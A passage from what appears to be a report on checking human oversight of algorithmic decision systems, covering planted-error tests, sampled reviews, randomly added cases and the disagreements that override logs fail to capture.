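or 21 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. To reduce the margin to five points, the centre would need about 370 planted profiles. It would also have to count how many correct profiles the counsellors rejected, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted mistake.

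The planted mistakes also have to resemble real ones. Allegheny's staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, so a test with only one kind could give a misleading result. The organisation must also remove each planted case before it affects anybody, because a child welfare agency, for example, could not reasonably send an investigator to a real family as part of a test.

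Staff can also decide some cases without the algorithm, which shows whether they still have the skills to judge its output. Where software selects people for investigation, the Dutch authority suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the software did not select. Investigators then cannot assume that there is a reason to suspect everyone on the list. The random cases also give some idea of whom the software misses, but each one burdens a person who may have done nothing wrong.

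Reviewing a sample of completed decisions takes less work than reviewing them all. The EDPS warns that a sample cannot prevent harm already done and may miss errors that affect a small group. The organisation should therefore sample more heavily where the risk is high or the system is uncertain. Sampling in this way is compatible with the ICO's rejection of spot checks, because a sample can show how well overseers work, but people whose cases fall outside it still get no human involvement.

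### What override logs miss

An override log records only the disagreements that staff enter as overrides. Suppose staff handle 1,000 cases and think the system is wrong in 100. They override it in 15 cases and follow it against their own judgement in 40. In another 25 they change the inputs until they get the result they want, and in the remaining 20 they settle the matter with a colleague outside the system. The log shows 15 overrides, which suggests that staff agreed with 98.5 per cent of the outputs, when they actually agreed with 90 per cent.

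Adjustments like those in the 25 cases can also distort the results of a test with planted mistakes. If a caseworker notices a planted error and corrects it by changing an answer, a test that counts only overrides will record the error as missed. The organisation might then send the caseworker for more training even though they caught the error.

An organisation has to look beyond the log to find the missing disagreements. It can keep earlier versions of the data so that a reviewer can see when a score changed after a worker had seen the result. Observers can watch the work, as researchers did in hospitals and call centres, and managers can ask which rules staff routinely break. The reasons for changes and broken rules matter more than their number, since a worker may have changed an answer to correct a typing error.

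Workers will not answer honestly if they can lose their jobs for it. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can itself make people less willing to question an algorithm, and recommends that organisations take care in how they conduct and explain it. An outside researcher who reports only totals may learn more than a manager who wants names. But an anonymous report cannot show who was accountable for a particular decision, so an organisation that learns about a justified workaround this way still has to create an official route for the next case.
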